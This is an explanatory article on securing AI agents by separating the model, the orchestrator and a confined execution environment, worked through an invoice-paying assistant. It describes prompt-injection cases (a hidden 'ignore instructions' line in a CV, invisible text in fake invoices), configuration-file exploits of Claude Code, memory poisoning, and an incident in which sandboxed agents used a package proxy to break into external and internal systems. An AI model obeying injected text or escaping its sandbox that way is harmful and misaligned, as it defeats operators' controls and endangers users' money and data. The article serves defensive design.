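# Separating the model, the orchestrator and the execution environment to secure AI agents

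## What the three parts of an agent are and why people separate them

An AI agent is a software system in which a generative model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and other software carries them out. A chatbot gives its text to a person, who decides what to do with it, whereas an agent sends the email, edits the file or moves the money itself. The term has no settled definition, as Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, noted in a March filing to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The filing instead described what agents have in common: they determine what actions to take and then take them on a user's behalf.

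An agent's model turns text into proposed actions or more text. The orchestrator, also called the harness or scaffold, is the code that runs the agent's loop. It builds the model's input, reads its output and dispatches the proposed actions. The execution environment is the process, container or virtual machine where those actions take effect, together with its files, network access and credentials. A tool is any function or service the agent can call, such as one that reads mail or makes a payment.

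Many agents don't keep these parts separate. A coding agent, for example, may execute the model's output as commands on a developer's own laptop, where those commands can access the developer's passwords. Some security researchers and vendors want to separate the parts, so that the model only proposes actions, ordinary code decides which ones go ahead, and a confined environment carries them out. That code, the orchestrator, counts as non-generative only if no model makes its decisions, so one that uses a second language model to check whether a payment looks all right does not qualify. Separation is attractive because people know how to inspect ordinary code, but nobody can predict how a model will handle a new email by reading its billions of parameters.

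### An invoice assistant

Take a company that receives a few hundred invoices a month by email and gives the job of paying them to an agent. The agent has four tools:

- read mail, which returns messages and attachments from the accounts mailbox;
- look up supplier, which returns an entry from the company's supplier register: name, verified bank account, contact address, agreed prices, open orders;
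- make payment, which takes an account number, an amount and a reference and sends them to the bank;
- send reply, which takes a recipient and a text.

Above all, the company wants to prevent payments to an attacker's account and leaks between suppliers, such as a reply to one paper merchant that contains the prices a competitor has agreed.

Payment fraud of this kind is much older than agents. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* describes business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a supplier's or executive's email account to redirect payments or change bank details. It works on small firms because they often approve emailed payment requests without checking them independently.

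Either harm can also happen without an attacker. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete the past month's mail and everything from one sender. The agent deletes all mail from the past month and all mail from that sender, when the user meant only that sender's messages from the past month. The agent stayed within its permissions and nothing malfunctioned. An invoice assistant could similarly leak prices by mistake if it confused two suppliers with similar names.

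### One payment, from email to bank

Suppose the paper merchant sends an invoice for €4,200. The orchestrator assembles the model's first input from the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the task of processing new mail. The model returns a request to read the mailbox. The orchestrator recognises the request, runs the tool in the execution environment, appends the message to the model's input and calls the model again. The model then returns a request for the merchant's register entry, which the orchestrator fetches in the same way. On the next call, the model returns a structured payment request containing an account number, the amount of €4,200 and the invoice number.

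At that moment no money has moved, because the request is only a string of characters in the orchestrator's memory. In a separated design, the orchestrator checks it against explicit rules, for example that the account must be the one registered for this supplier and that the amount must not exceed the open order. If the request breaks a rule, the orchestrator refuses it and tells the model. If it passes, the orchestrator hands it to the execution environment, where a process that holds the bank credential submits the payment to the bank. The model never has the credential. The orchestrator logs the bank's answer and adds it to the model's input. The loop repeats until the model returns a closing message or the orchestrator reaches its step limit.

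### Two published ways of dividing an agent

An agent can also be divided differently. Anthropic told NIST that four layers determine what an agent can do in practice: the model, the tools it can invoke, the harness that orchestrates their use, and the environment that sets the security boundaries. In July 2026, engineers at Red Hat, the enterprise Linux company, published a blueprint for running agents that keeps the model, harness and sandbox separate because each has its own lifecycle, scales differently and has different security requirements.

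| Function | Anthropic | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Turning text into proposed actions | Model | Model, run as a stateless service |
| Running the loop and keeping context | Harness | Harness |
| Doing what the agent calls for | Tools, as a layer of their own | Mostly services outside the sandbox, behind a gateway |
| Limiting files, programs and network | Environment | Sandbox |

For someone inspecting an agent, where the harness sits matters more than the more visible difference in tools. In Red Hat's blueprint, a supervisor process starts first, fetches the rules, installs filters in the operating system's kernel and then launches the harness as its child, so the harness runs inside the confinement. A separate gateway authorises each tool call using the agent's identity token and never reads the prompt. Anthropic describes the harness as the place every action passes through, and therefore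 the natural place for logging and verification. The invoice assistant's account check could run in the orchestrator or in a gateway in front of the payment service, and its location would determine which code the inspector has to read.

Red Hat also describes a variant in which many agents share one central loop. The operator can then enforce rules in one place and keep one audit trail, and the programs that use the loop never hold tool credentials. But a single failure can affect every agent that shares the loop.

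The two companies agree on the main point. Anthropic observes that most security evaluation looks at the model, but that the harness and the environment determine what happens once something has gone wrong. A model that falls for a trick inside a tight sandbox with narrow tools does little damage, but it can do a great deal if it has broad file access and a store of passwords.

### Prompt injection

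The trick is usually prompt injection, a term dating from 2022 for text in the agent's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so. The attacker needs no other access to the system, so anyone with an email address could try the same thing on an agent that reads an accounts mailbox.

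In March 2026 Anthropic still based its list of threats to agents on its own research and red-teaming (staged attacks by friendly testers) rather than on observed incidents. Reports of real attempts followed within months. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October another firm, Barracuda, found phishing emails aimed at both human readers and AI assistants (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The case closest to the invoice assistant is a campaign that Sublime Security observed on October 22 (Trent, 2026, *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*). Financial controllers received fake invoices for around $88,000, with invented reply chains and a discount about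 to expire. The emails also contained a second message that an email-reading agent could see but a person could not.

A developer can't simply tell the model which text to obey, because the model receives instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next token. David C explains this by comparison with SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's data to the database engine separately, so the engine can never interpret the data as a command.

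Vendors do mark parts of that sequence with role labels, such as user or tool output, and train models to give tool output less authority. To test how well these labels work, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained simple classifiers to detect each passage's label from a model's internal activations. They then applied the classifiers to text whose style contradicted its label. The classifiers mostly identified text that sounded like a user as the user's, even under a tool label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. A model may therefore give an email that reads like an order from the finance director some of the director's authority, whatever label the orchestrator puts on it.

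Models have still become much harder to fool. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on its Opus 5 model in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures from August, in which its GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but on 3.77% when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content.

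Such rates may be good enough for an assistant that drafts summaries, but they are a problem for one that pays invoices, because an attacker can keep trying. If each of a hundred hostile emails had an independent 3% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, and a model that resists one version of a trick may well resist similar ones, so the true figure could be far lower. But no measured rate, however small, can show that the assistant never pays an account outside the register. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully cured and advises designers to focus on deterministic safeguards, outside the language model, that constrain what the system can do.

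### Terms from operating-system security

Engineers faced a version of this problem around 1970, when the US Air Force wanted a single computer to serve people with different security clearances. Some of these people could write and run their own programs, any of which might be hostile. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what its user may do. Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely. Without the third requirement, Anderson argued, nobody can know that the check works in all cases, so there is no basis for certifying the system.

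Anderson gave GCOS III, an operating system of the time, as a cautionary example. Its hardware kept each user program within its own area of memory, but most of the system's own code ran with that check suspended, even when acting for a user. With its supporting software, the operating system came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse if the whole of it were treated as the reference monitor.

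Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, two of which recur throughout the writing on agents. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Least privilege gives each program and user only the access the job needs, which limits the damage from an error and shortens the list of programs to audit when a privilege is misused. Saltzer and Schroeder also agreed with Anderson that the protection mechanism should be small, and added a reason. Ordinary use does not exercise improper access paths, so mistakes there go unnoticed without a line-by-line inspection of the software, which is feasible only if the software is small.

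*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several US universities, among others, applies these ideas to agents, with the model in the role of the hostile program. A policy is the set of explicit rules for which actions and data flows are allowed. An authorized user, administrator or developer writes it, and nothing in an email can make it more permissive. The reference monitor permits or refuses each requested action according to the policy, and complete mediation here means that no action can take effect without passing the monitor. The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components whose failure can break the security claim. It includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanism, the policy and the monitor. It excludes the model and most tools, but includes any tool that enforcement depends on.

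Least privilege gives the invoice assistant access to the accounts mailbox and no other. It also limits how the assistant can use each tool. Anthropic points out that an agent that makes payments does not need to pay arbitrary recipients. Red Hat concedes that its gateway cannot stop the misuse of a tool the agent is entitled to call, and the assistant is entitled to make payments. A useful rule therefore has to check the account number as well as the name of the tool. Preventing the leak between suppliers requires another type of rule, known as information-flow control, which restricts where data from a given source may go.

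### Review, audit and certification

Review means examining a design and its code. For example, an engineer reads the function that compares account numbers and checks what it does when the register returns nothing. Audit means examining a system or its records against criteria, such as by matching each entry in last quarter's payment log to the register. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a system meets stated requirements, which a bank or an insurer might rely on without seeing the code. The invoice assistant could pass a careful review and still fail its audit if someone switched off the account check in March to clear a backlog.

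Older texts use the words differently. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines "certify" as checking the accuracy, correctness and completeness of a protection mechanism, which would now count as review. The glossary in the *Orange Book Preamble*, from the US Defense Department's evaluation criteria of the 1980s, defines an audit trail as a set of records that document processing. It uses a separate term, accreditation, for the official authorisation of a system to process sensitive information in its operational environment.

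### The argument for separation

With these terms the case for separating the parts fits into five steps.

1. The model may propose anything at all. The cause may be an injected instruction, a misreading or a fault in training, and the argument does not depend on which.
2. A proposal is only text until software outside the model acts on it.
3. If every route from proposal to effect runs through the reference monitor, then only actions that the policy permits can take effect.
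4. The monitor, the policy and the execution environment consist of ordinary code and configuration. People can read them, test them and fix them in a numbered version.
5. A claim such as "no payment goes to an account outside the register" should therefore rest on those parts alone, and on nothing about the model's good behaviour.

Most advocates of the design share this outline, though the exact premises take more care to state. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes no assumption about how the model behaves or how well it resists manipulation, and calls for a security argument that holds whichever model is in use. Red Hat writes that the path of a request in its blueprint keeps the same shape "even against a hostile model". If the design works as promised, the company with the invoices could switch to a newer model that nobody there has studied, leave the other parts as they are,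 and still make the same claim about its payments.

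## Deciding which parts must be trusted

The company wants to claim that no payment goes to an account outside the supplier register. A reviewer starts by working out what that claim depends on, because those parts need inspection and the rest can wait. Written out, the claim has five premises:

1. The model is untrusted. Nothing in the argument depends on what it proposes.
2. Every action is mediated. No payment request reaches the bank without passing the account check.
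3. The policy is right. "Pay only accounts in the register" is what the company actually wants, and the register is accurate.
4. The enforcing code is correct. The check really compares the two account numbers, and refuses if the register returns nothing.
5. The execution environment confines. Code running in it cannot read the bank credential, edit the register or alter the check.

These premises must hold against the attacker described in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, who controls or influences what the agent reads, such as web pages, documents and tool outputs, but has no access to the model's internals and has not already broken into the trusted parts. The model is also a possible attacker of those parts, so any interface it can reach must cope with hostile input, just as an operating system's kernel must cope with any call a malicious program makes. For instance, the account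 check should handle an account number ten million characters long without failing. A blocked attempt is not a violation, so the claim would still be true if the model requested a thousand fraudulent payments in a night and the check blocked them all.

The first premise fails when someone has relied on the model. For example, a company may have no rule against paying an invoice twice because the model has always detected duplicates. That protection may disappear when the company switches models.

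Even a perfect policy doesn't help if mediation fails. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an incident in which OpenAI was training and evaluating agents in sandboxes with restricted network access and some model-level safeguards turned off. The agents found that a shared service for downloading software packages would make internet requests on their behalf. Without direction from any outside attacker, they used it to break into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and to gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

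Money can go to the wrong place even when every part works as designed, if the policy itself is wrong. Errors in the code instead make the system behave differently from the written rule. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives an example from file access. A check that validates a file path before resolving symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations, will approve a link inside a permitted folder that leads outside it. The other premises depend on the fifth, because if code written by the model can read the bank credential, it can contact the bank directly and payments are no longer mediated.

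### When the trusted base includes a model

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, doubt that models can easily be excluded from the trusted computing base (TCB). They argue that the model is central to the TCB in many agents, and that its behaviour is probabilistic. They compare this with the NX bit, a hardware setting that stops a processor from running data as code, and ask whether anyone could build memory protection on an NX bit that worked only some of the time. A monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still allows 1%, and attackers have search techniques for finding such inputs. No one can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy, and the paper calls building provable defences on such a base "a challenging—perhaps impossible—task".

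Several of the same researchers later wrote *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which puts the model outside the TCB. The two positions are compatible, because what belongs in the TCB depends on the claim. The model can stay outside the TCB for the claim "No payment goes outside the register". But no ordinary code can recognise a misleading reply, so the model is in the TCB for the claim "The assistant never sends a misleading reply", however the engineers divide the agent.

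The worry is strongest when the rules depend on the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project. The agent should only be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but nobody could have written that rule before the user made the request. Developers are therefore tempted to let a model write it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that this makes the TCB probabilistic again.

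### Finding generative parts in the orchestrator

A vendor may call an orchestrator non-generative in good faith and still be wrong, since model calls can sit in libraries, remote services and optional features. A reviewer can look for them in four steps:

1. List every call to a model. Search the code and its dependencies, and record network traffic during a run to catch calls that the search missed.
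2. Follow each output to the place where the orchestrator uses it.
3. Replace the output, on paper or in a test, with the worst text an attacker could choose. If the security claim still holds, the call is outside the TCB. If not, it is inside, and the orchestrator is not non-generative for that claim.
4. Repeat the third step for anything the main model can write and trusted code later reads, such as memory, settings and summaries.

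*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, mostly for coding agents, and divides each into seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, coordination of subagents, and extensions. This division helps locate generative parts, which can appear in several subsystems. For example, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a model to review approvals alongside its fixed rules and sandbox.

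**Model-written policies.** A model that writes the policy is in the TCB, because the payment claim fails if the model writes "allow everything". Ordinary code can keep the model out of the TCB by letting the model's rules only narrow a policy that a person wrote. Even the worst possible output then can't permit a payment outside the register. A plan that a model writes and an interpreter executes is a different case, because the interpreter can check each step.

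**Classifier approvals.** Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the developer before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests and paid less attention over time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement in which fixed rules allow read-only tools and edits inside the project folder, while a classifier model decides on the rest, including shell commands. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output, so persuasive text in either can't sway it directly.

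In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something in the session for the user's consent. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced. Anthropic describes the classifier as one layer of defence, to use inside a sandbox, but a reviewer still has to include it in the TCB for any claim that depends on its refusals.

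Harnesses shorten the history when a long task outgrows the amount of text a model can take in. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found summarisers in all five coding harnesses it examined. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), SWE-agent uses fixed rules that keep the first and the latest observations, while some other agents have a model write a summary. The choice of method doesn't affect the account check, because a false summary can only mislead the model, which is already assumed to be untrusted. It does affect leaks between suppliers, because a summary of two merchants' emails has to carry the labels of both, and trusted code has to attach them.

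*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an attacker could use a document or website to plant instructions in the Memories feature of ChatGPT's macOS app. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. An invoice assistant could safely use this kind of memory for notes that only the model reads, but not for "verified" bank details that the account check relies on.

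Many agents now pass work to subagents, which are also model-driven and have their own instructions and tools. If those subagents have different permissions, routing a task to one of them is a security decision, and in many systems a model makes that decision.

### An experiment on orchestrators that are models

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tested how well models make that choice. In each of 1,890 tasks, a coordinating model could make changes only through four subagents. One had a risky goal, such as carrying out an attack hidden in a web page, while the other three served the user. The researchers could show the coordinator labels for the subagents, such as whether each came from the coordinator's own model family, and could swap the labels without changing the models behind them. They collected 27,826 valid runs from eight coordinating models in three harnesses.

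The coordinator obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. Reversing the labels had a much smaller effect on execution, which the risky answer governed in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones.

The headline result concerns runs in which another subagent contradicted the risky answer. The coordinator acted on the risky answer anyway in 72.0% of them on average. This figure describes a minority of runs, since contradicting evidence turned up in only about a quarter of tasks when coordinators chose freely whom to consult. But counting damage alone would have hidden the problem. Kimi-K2.6 acted on the contradicted answer every time, yet caused the second-least final harm of the eight models in its harness. (Another model graded the runs, and its agreement with human experts was good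 but not perfect.)

Mao and colleagues also tested defences with one of the coordinators. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures, although final harm rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. Proving that the labels were genuine increased final harm in all three, which the researchers attributed to the labels becoming more credible.

A reviewer should prefer a design in which the choice of subagent carries no authority. If every subagent's payment requests go through the same account check, bad routing wastes time but can't send money to an account outside the register. Otherwise, an agent with few privileges can induce a more privileged one to act for it and so get around controls that would have stopped a single agent, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a response to NIST from the AI search company Perplexity.

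### Where the agent loop runs

The orchestrator's location also affects what a reviewer has to trust. Anthropic has tried several arrangements. Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, including the orchestrator's loop. The machine could reach a folder the user had chosen and a settings folder, but no other files on the computer, and the user's credentials stayed outside it. No component could exempt a command from this confinement. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to confine each command, so a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead to a command running unconfined.

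Anthropic later moved Cowork's loop out of the virtual machine to improve reliability, leaving only code execution inside. Before the change, Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start, whereas a loop outside it can still answer the user and help find the fault. Anthropic considers the security impact minimal because the virtual machine still controls file and network access for the code the agent executes. That is fair for the code, but the loop now handles the model's output on the user's own computer, where a bug in the loop could do more damage. A reviewer therefore has to add the loop to the trusted computing base (TCB).

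Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the machine. They were hard to audit there and prone to break when the machine updated, and some needed to reach programs on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which to allow.

In another product, moving the loop out of the container made the agent safer. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that originally kept the loop, the session log, the model's generated code and credentials in one container. To reach the credentials, an injected prompt only had to get the model to read its own environment. Anthropic took the loop out of the container and put the credentials where generated code can't reach them, either in a vault behind a proxy or, for code repositories, in the connection set up at the start. The median time to the first word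 of a response also fell by roughly 60%, because a session no longer had to wait for a container it might never use.

NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture* runs the agent, its tools and their execution context in one virtual machine, but places important limits beyond the agent's control. A platform-level firewall blocks any internet destination that is not on an approved list. A proxy adds credentials to outgoing requests, so the agent never holds them, and only an operator can change the policy. This design supports a claim such as "the agent contacts no unlisted host" without requiring trust in the loop. It would not support the payment claim if the loop performed the account check, because code that the agent runs in the same machine might tamper with the check. NVIDIA mentions a future variant that puts the agent in a separate control plane, but the current design does not include it.

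### When the boundary takes effect

A security boundary only protects the user once it is in force. When a user opens a project, coding agents usually ask whether the user trusts the folder. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three flaws in how Claude Code handled this step. Their team at the security firm Check Point reported the flaws between July and October 2025. All three could be exploited through configuration files stored in the project, which any contributor could edit.

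In the first, a hook (a command that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments) ran as soon as the user accepted the prompt, without the separate confirmation that shell commands normally required. In the second, the project's settings approved the project's own tool servers in advance, and the servers' start-up commands ran while the prompt was still on the screen. In the third, the settings redirected Claude Code's traffic to an attacker's server, and Claude Code sent its first requests, which included the user's access key, before the user had answered the prompt.

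In Anthropic's account and Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, the hook ran before the prompt, when the user had agreed to nothing. For a reviewer, this is a different fault from the one in Check Point's test, where the hook ran just after the prompt and the user had agreed to something without learning what it included.

Anthropic fixed the early-execution flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user to answer the prompt before it reads or runs project settings, but similar flaws kept appearing. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) records that checking the version of Yarn, a package manager, could run a project's code before the prompt. In March 2026, OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) reported that Claude Code read its permission mode from the project's settings before deciding whether to show the prompt, so a hostile project could switch the prompt off.

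Correct timing doesn't settle what the user's approval covers. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI all start a project's own tool servers as soon as the developer gives it, and that an attack on automated build machines needs no keypress.

The reviewer's list should therefore include everything the orchestrator reads before the reference monitor starts, and who can write to each item. If the invoice assistant saved attachments in the folder it loads its settings from, an emailed file might change the payment rules at the next restart.

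### How small the trusted base is in practice

Several proposals borrow from operating systems to keep the trusted computing base (TCB) small. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a minimal kernel that only isolates memory, schedules processor time and keeps cryptographic measurements of what is running. Agents can't call the kernel. Each agent runs in a capsule whose interfaces the system generates from a declared list of needs, so an agent that doesn't list network access has no function for opening a connection. A layer called the Logic Shutter checks each request against the declaration. A gateway, which holds the credentials and handles the network protocols, then carries out approved requests.

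The kernel in this design may well be small enough to verify, but a claim about payments would also depend on the Logic Shutter, the gateway with all its protocol code, the interface generator, and the declarations, which Zhao and colleagues assume come from a trusted source.

In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) object that even the most capable governance tools share a process with the agent they govern. They propose instead a mandatory layer, backed by the ordinary operating system's kernel, that controls identity, input, memory and execution. This design is harder to bypass but requires trusting a lot of code.

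In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) place the policy engine, the sandbox controls and the audit subsystem, among other parts, inside the boundary, and models, summarisers and classifiers outside it. They acknowledge that some policy decisions, such as whether a document is sensitive, may depend on a classifier, and write that deterministic enforcement then applies to the outcome and not to the classifier. But if the classifier wrongly labels a confidential price list harmless, the enforcement code will let it out. The classifier is therefore part of the trusted computing base (TCB) for any claim about leaks, even though the paper places it outside the boundary.

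Most existing harnesses are large. The code that Barbaste and colleagues studied runs to about four million lines, or well over 300,000 per system on average. GCOS III, which Anderson thought too big to analyse, had a lower count, though it was measured in machine instructions rather than lines of code. Mini-SWE-Agent implements some form of all seven subsystems in only about 100 lines, but its only safety controls are limits on cost and the number of steps. Any confinement has to come from the operating system or container it runs in.

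How much of a large harness must be trusted depends on which parts run in the same process as the check. Li and colleagues point out that plugins in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, run inside the central gateway's process and inherit its privileges. Every plugin is therefore part of the TCB. The age of the code matters as well as its size. In Anthropic's experience, the standard hypervisors and sandboxing tools held up, but a network proxy it had written itself failed. A few hundred lines of new code may deserve more of a reviewer's time than a hypervisor that skilled attackers have been trying to break for years.

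For the invoice assistant, the simplest arrangement is probably to put the account check in a separate payment service and give only that service the bank credential. The reviewer then reads the service, the code that maintains the register, and the configuration that isolates both from everything else, and trusts the operating system based on its track record. The reviewer doesn't need to read the harness to check this claim, however large the harness is.

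## Reviewing the orchestrator

When a separate payment service checks the account, a reviewer can establish where money may go without reading the agent's loop. The company also worries that a reply might reveal one supplier's prices to another, which is harder to check outside the orchestrator. A payment service can compare two account numbers, but a mail service that receives the sentence "We usually pay €38 a box" can't determine whose price that is, because only the orchestrator had access to the number's source.

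An ordinary orchestrator discards that information by appending every email and register entry to one long model input. After that, any of them may have influenced any word the model produces. Several newer designs keep the sources separate, so a reviewer can determine what an email can affect by reading ordinary code.

### Two models with separate jobs

The idea goes back to *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, wanted an assistant that could update a to-do list from a colleague's latest email. But anyone could email the assistant an order to delete all the user's mail.

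The pattern divides the work between two models. A privileged model has the tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary code runs between them and stores the quarantined model's output in named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading their contents.

An instruction hidden in an email now reaches only a model that can't act on it, though it can still corrupt that model's answer. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an agent that shows a quarantined model the user's private notes and an attacker's email, asks it to write a reply to the email, and sends the reply. The injected text makes the quarantined model quote the notes in its reply, so the agent sends them to the attacker while calling only the tools it would have called anyway.

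### An invoice in CaMeL

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, published from Google DeepMind, that adds checks on the data itself. Willison welcomed it as a remedy for a flaw in the dual-model pattern. It works in five steps:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It sees no emails or documents.
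2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. Whenever a tool returns something, the interpreter labels it with its origin and with who may read it.
3. If the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which must answer in a fixed format, such as a number and a date.
4. The interpreter works out the label of each new value from the values that went into it.
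5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against the policy. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

Suppose an accountant asks the invoice assistant to pay the paper merchant's new invoice and confirm. The privileged model might write:

```
mail    = read_mail(sender="paper merchant", newest=True)
invoice = ask_quarantined("Find the amount and invoice number", mail)
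entry   = look_up_supplier("paper merchant")
make_payment(entry.account, invoice.amount, invoice.number)
send_reply(entry.address, "We have paid invoice " + invoice.number)
```

| Value | Origin | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mail` | The merchant's email | No | Company, merchant |
| `invoice.amount`, `invoice.number` | The quarantined model's reading of `mail` | No | Company, merchant |
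| `entry.account`, `entry.address` | The supplier register | Yes | Company, merchant |
| Text of the reply | The plan's own words and `invoice.number` | No | Company, merchant |

Suppose the policy requires a trusted account number, accepts an untrusted amount up to the value of the open order, and allows a reply only to people permitted to read everything in it. Both calls then pass. If the email also claims that the merchant has changed banks, the quarantined model may treat the claim as true, but the payment still goes to the registered account because the plan never takes the account number from the email.

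If the accountant instead tells the assistant to pay "the account on the invoice", the plan passes `invoice.account` to `make_payment`. That value is untrusted, so the interpreter blocks the call or prompts the accountant to confirm it.

The interpreter would also block a reply to the merchant that the quarantined model drafted after reading two suppliers' price lists. The merchant may read only one of the lists, so only the company may read the draft. This holds even if the draft mentions no prices, because the interpreter can't trace what influenced the wording.

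A reviewer of this orchestrator reads the interpreter, the code that labels each tool's results, and the policy. The privileged model's plan may differ from day to day, but emails can't influence how the model writes it, and the interpreter checks the plan's calls. The model is therefore outside the trusted computing base (TCB) for the claim "no payment goes outside the register", although the claim "the assistant pays the invoice the accountant meant" still depends on it.

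### Tasks lost to the policy checks

AgentDojo is a benchmark that plants prompt injections in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) propose a design that competes with CaMeL. They reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with the policy checks off and then on. They also paired the tasks with nine attacks, but some of CaMeL's runs under attack did not finish.

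| CaMeL on AgentDojo banking | Checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without attack, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Tasks completed without attack, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| Successful attacks, MiMo-v2.5 | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |

With so few tasks, the completion rate with checks on is uncertain by about 27 percentage points either way. Even so, the checks reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half, and they stopped few attacks because few were left. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file read that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Writing the plan before reading anything defeats almost all of those attacks without any policy.

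Two of the five attacks that succeeded with checks off show how a plan can remove that protection. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a small interpreter with one instruction for each tool. Although the plan was fixed, it treated the file's contents as commands, so whoever wrote the file could call any tool.

Several tasks in the banking suite resemble paying an invoice, in that the agent reads an untrusted file and makes a payment based on it. The agent cannot complete these tasks under a policy that accepts only trusted payment details. The invoice assistant is less affected because the company keeps a register, which provides a trusted source for the most important detail.

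### Objections from an enterprise vendor

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, raise several practical objections to CaMeL on behalf of SentinelAI, a security company. One is that CaMeL trusts the user's request, but a phishing message could persuade an employee to paste an attacker's text into it. This matters less for an assistant with a standing task than for one that accepts any request. Tallam and Miller suggest screening requests for suspicious phrases, which would catch some attacks but can't guarantee catching all of them.

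CaMeL controls what goes into tools but doesn't check what the user reads. A summary of a PDF could repeat a hidden line telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address, and the reader might do it. Tallam and Miller propose having a language model audit the output. That model would then belong to the trusted computing base (TCB) for any claim that depends on the audit.

Some leaks bypass the labels. If a program fetches a harmless web page as many times as a secret number, the web server's log reveals that number. An error that occurs only for certain secrets reveals one bit, and running time can reveal more. CaMeL has a STRICT mode that also labels values according to the conditions that control them. Tallam and Miller propose switching it on automatically for any loop whose length depends on a secret. They also propose capping such loops, replacing exceptions with ordinary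 return values and padding running times.

They object to the cost of using two models, which roughly doubles the number of calls. They calculate from response times for GPT-4, a 2023 model, that reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds. Current models have different speeds, but they still require the extra calls. Caching plans and using ordinary parsers for structured data cut cost and delay by up to half in the company's internal tests, which Tallam and Miller don't describe.

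The invoice assistant's task hardly changes, so the company could also have a person review one plan, cache it, and run it every day without a model writing any plans.

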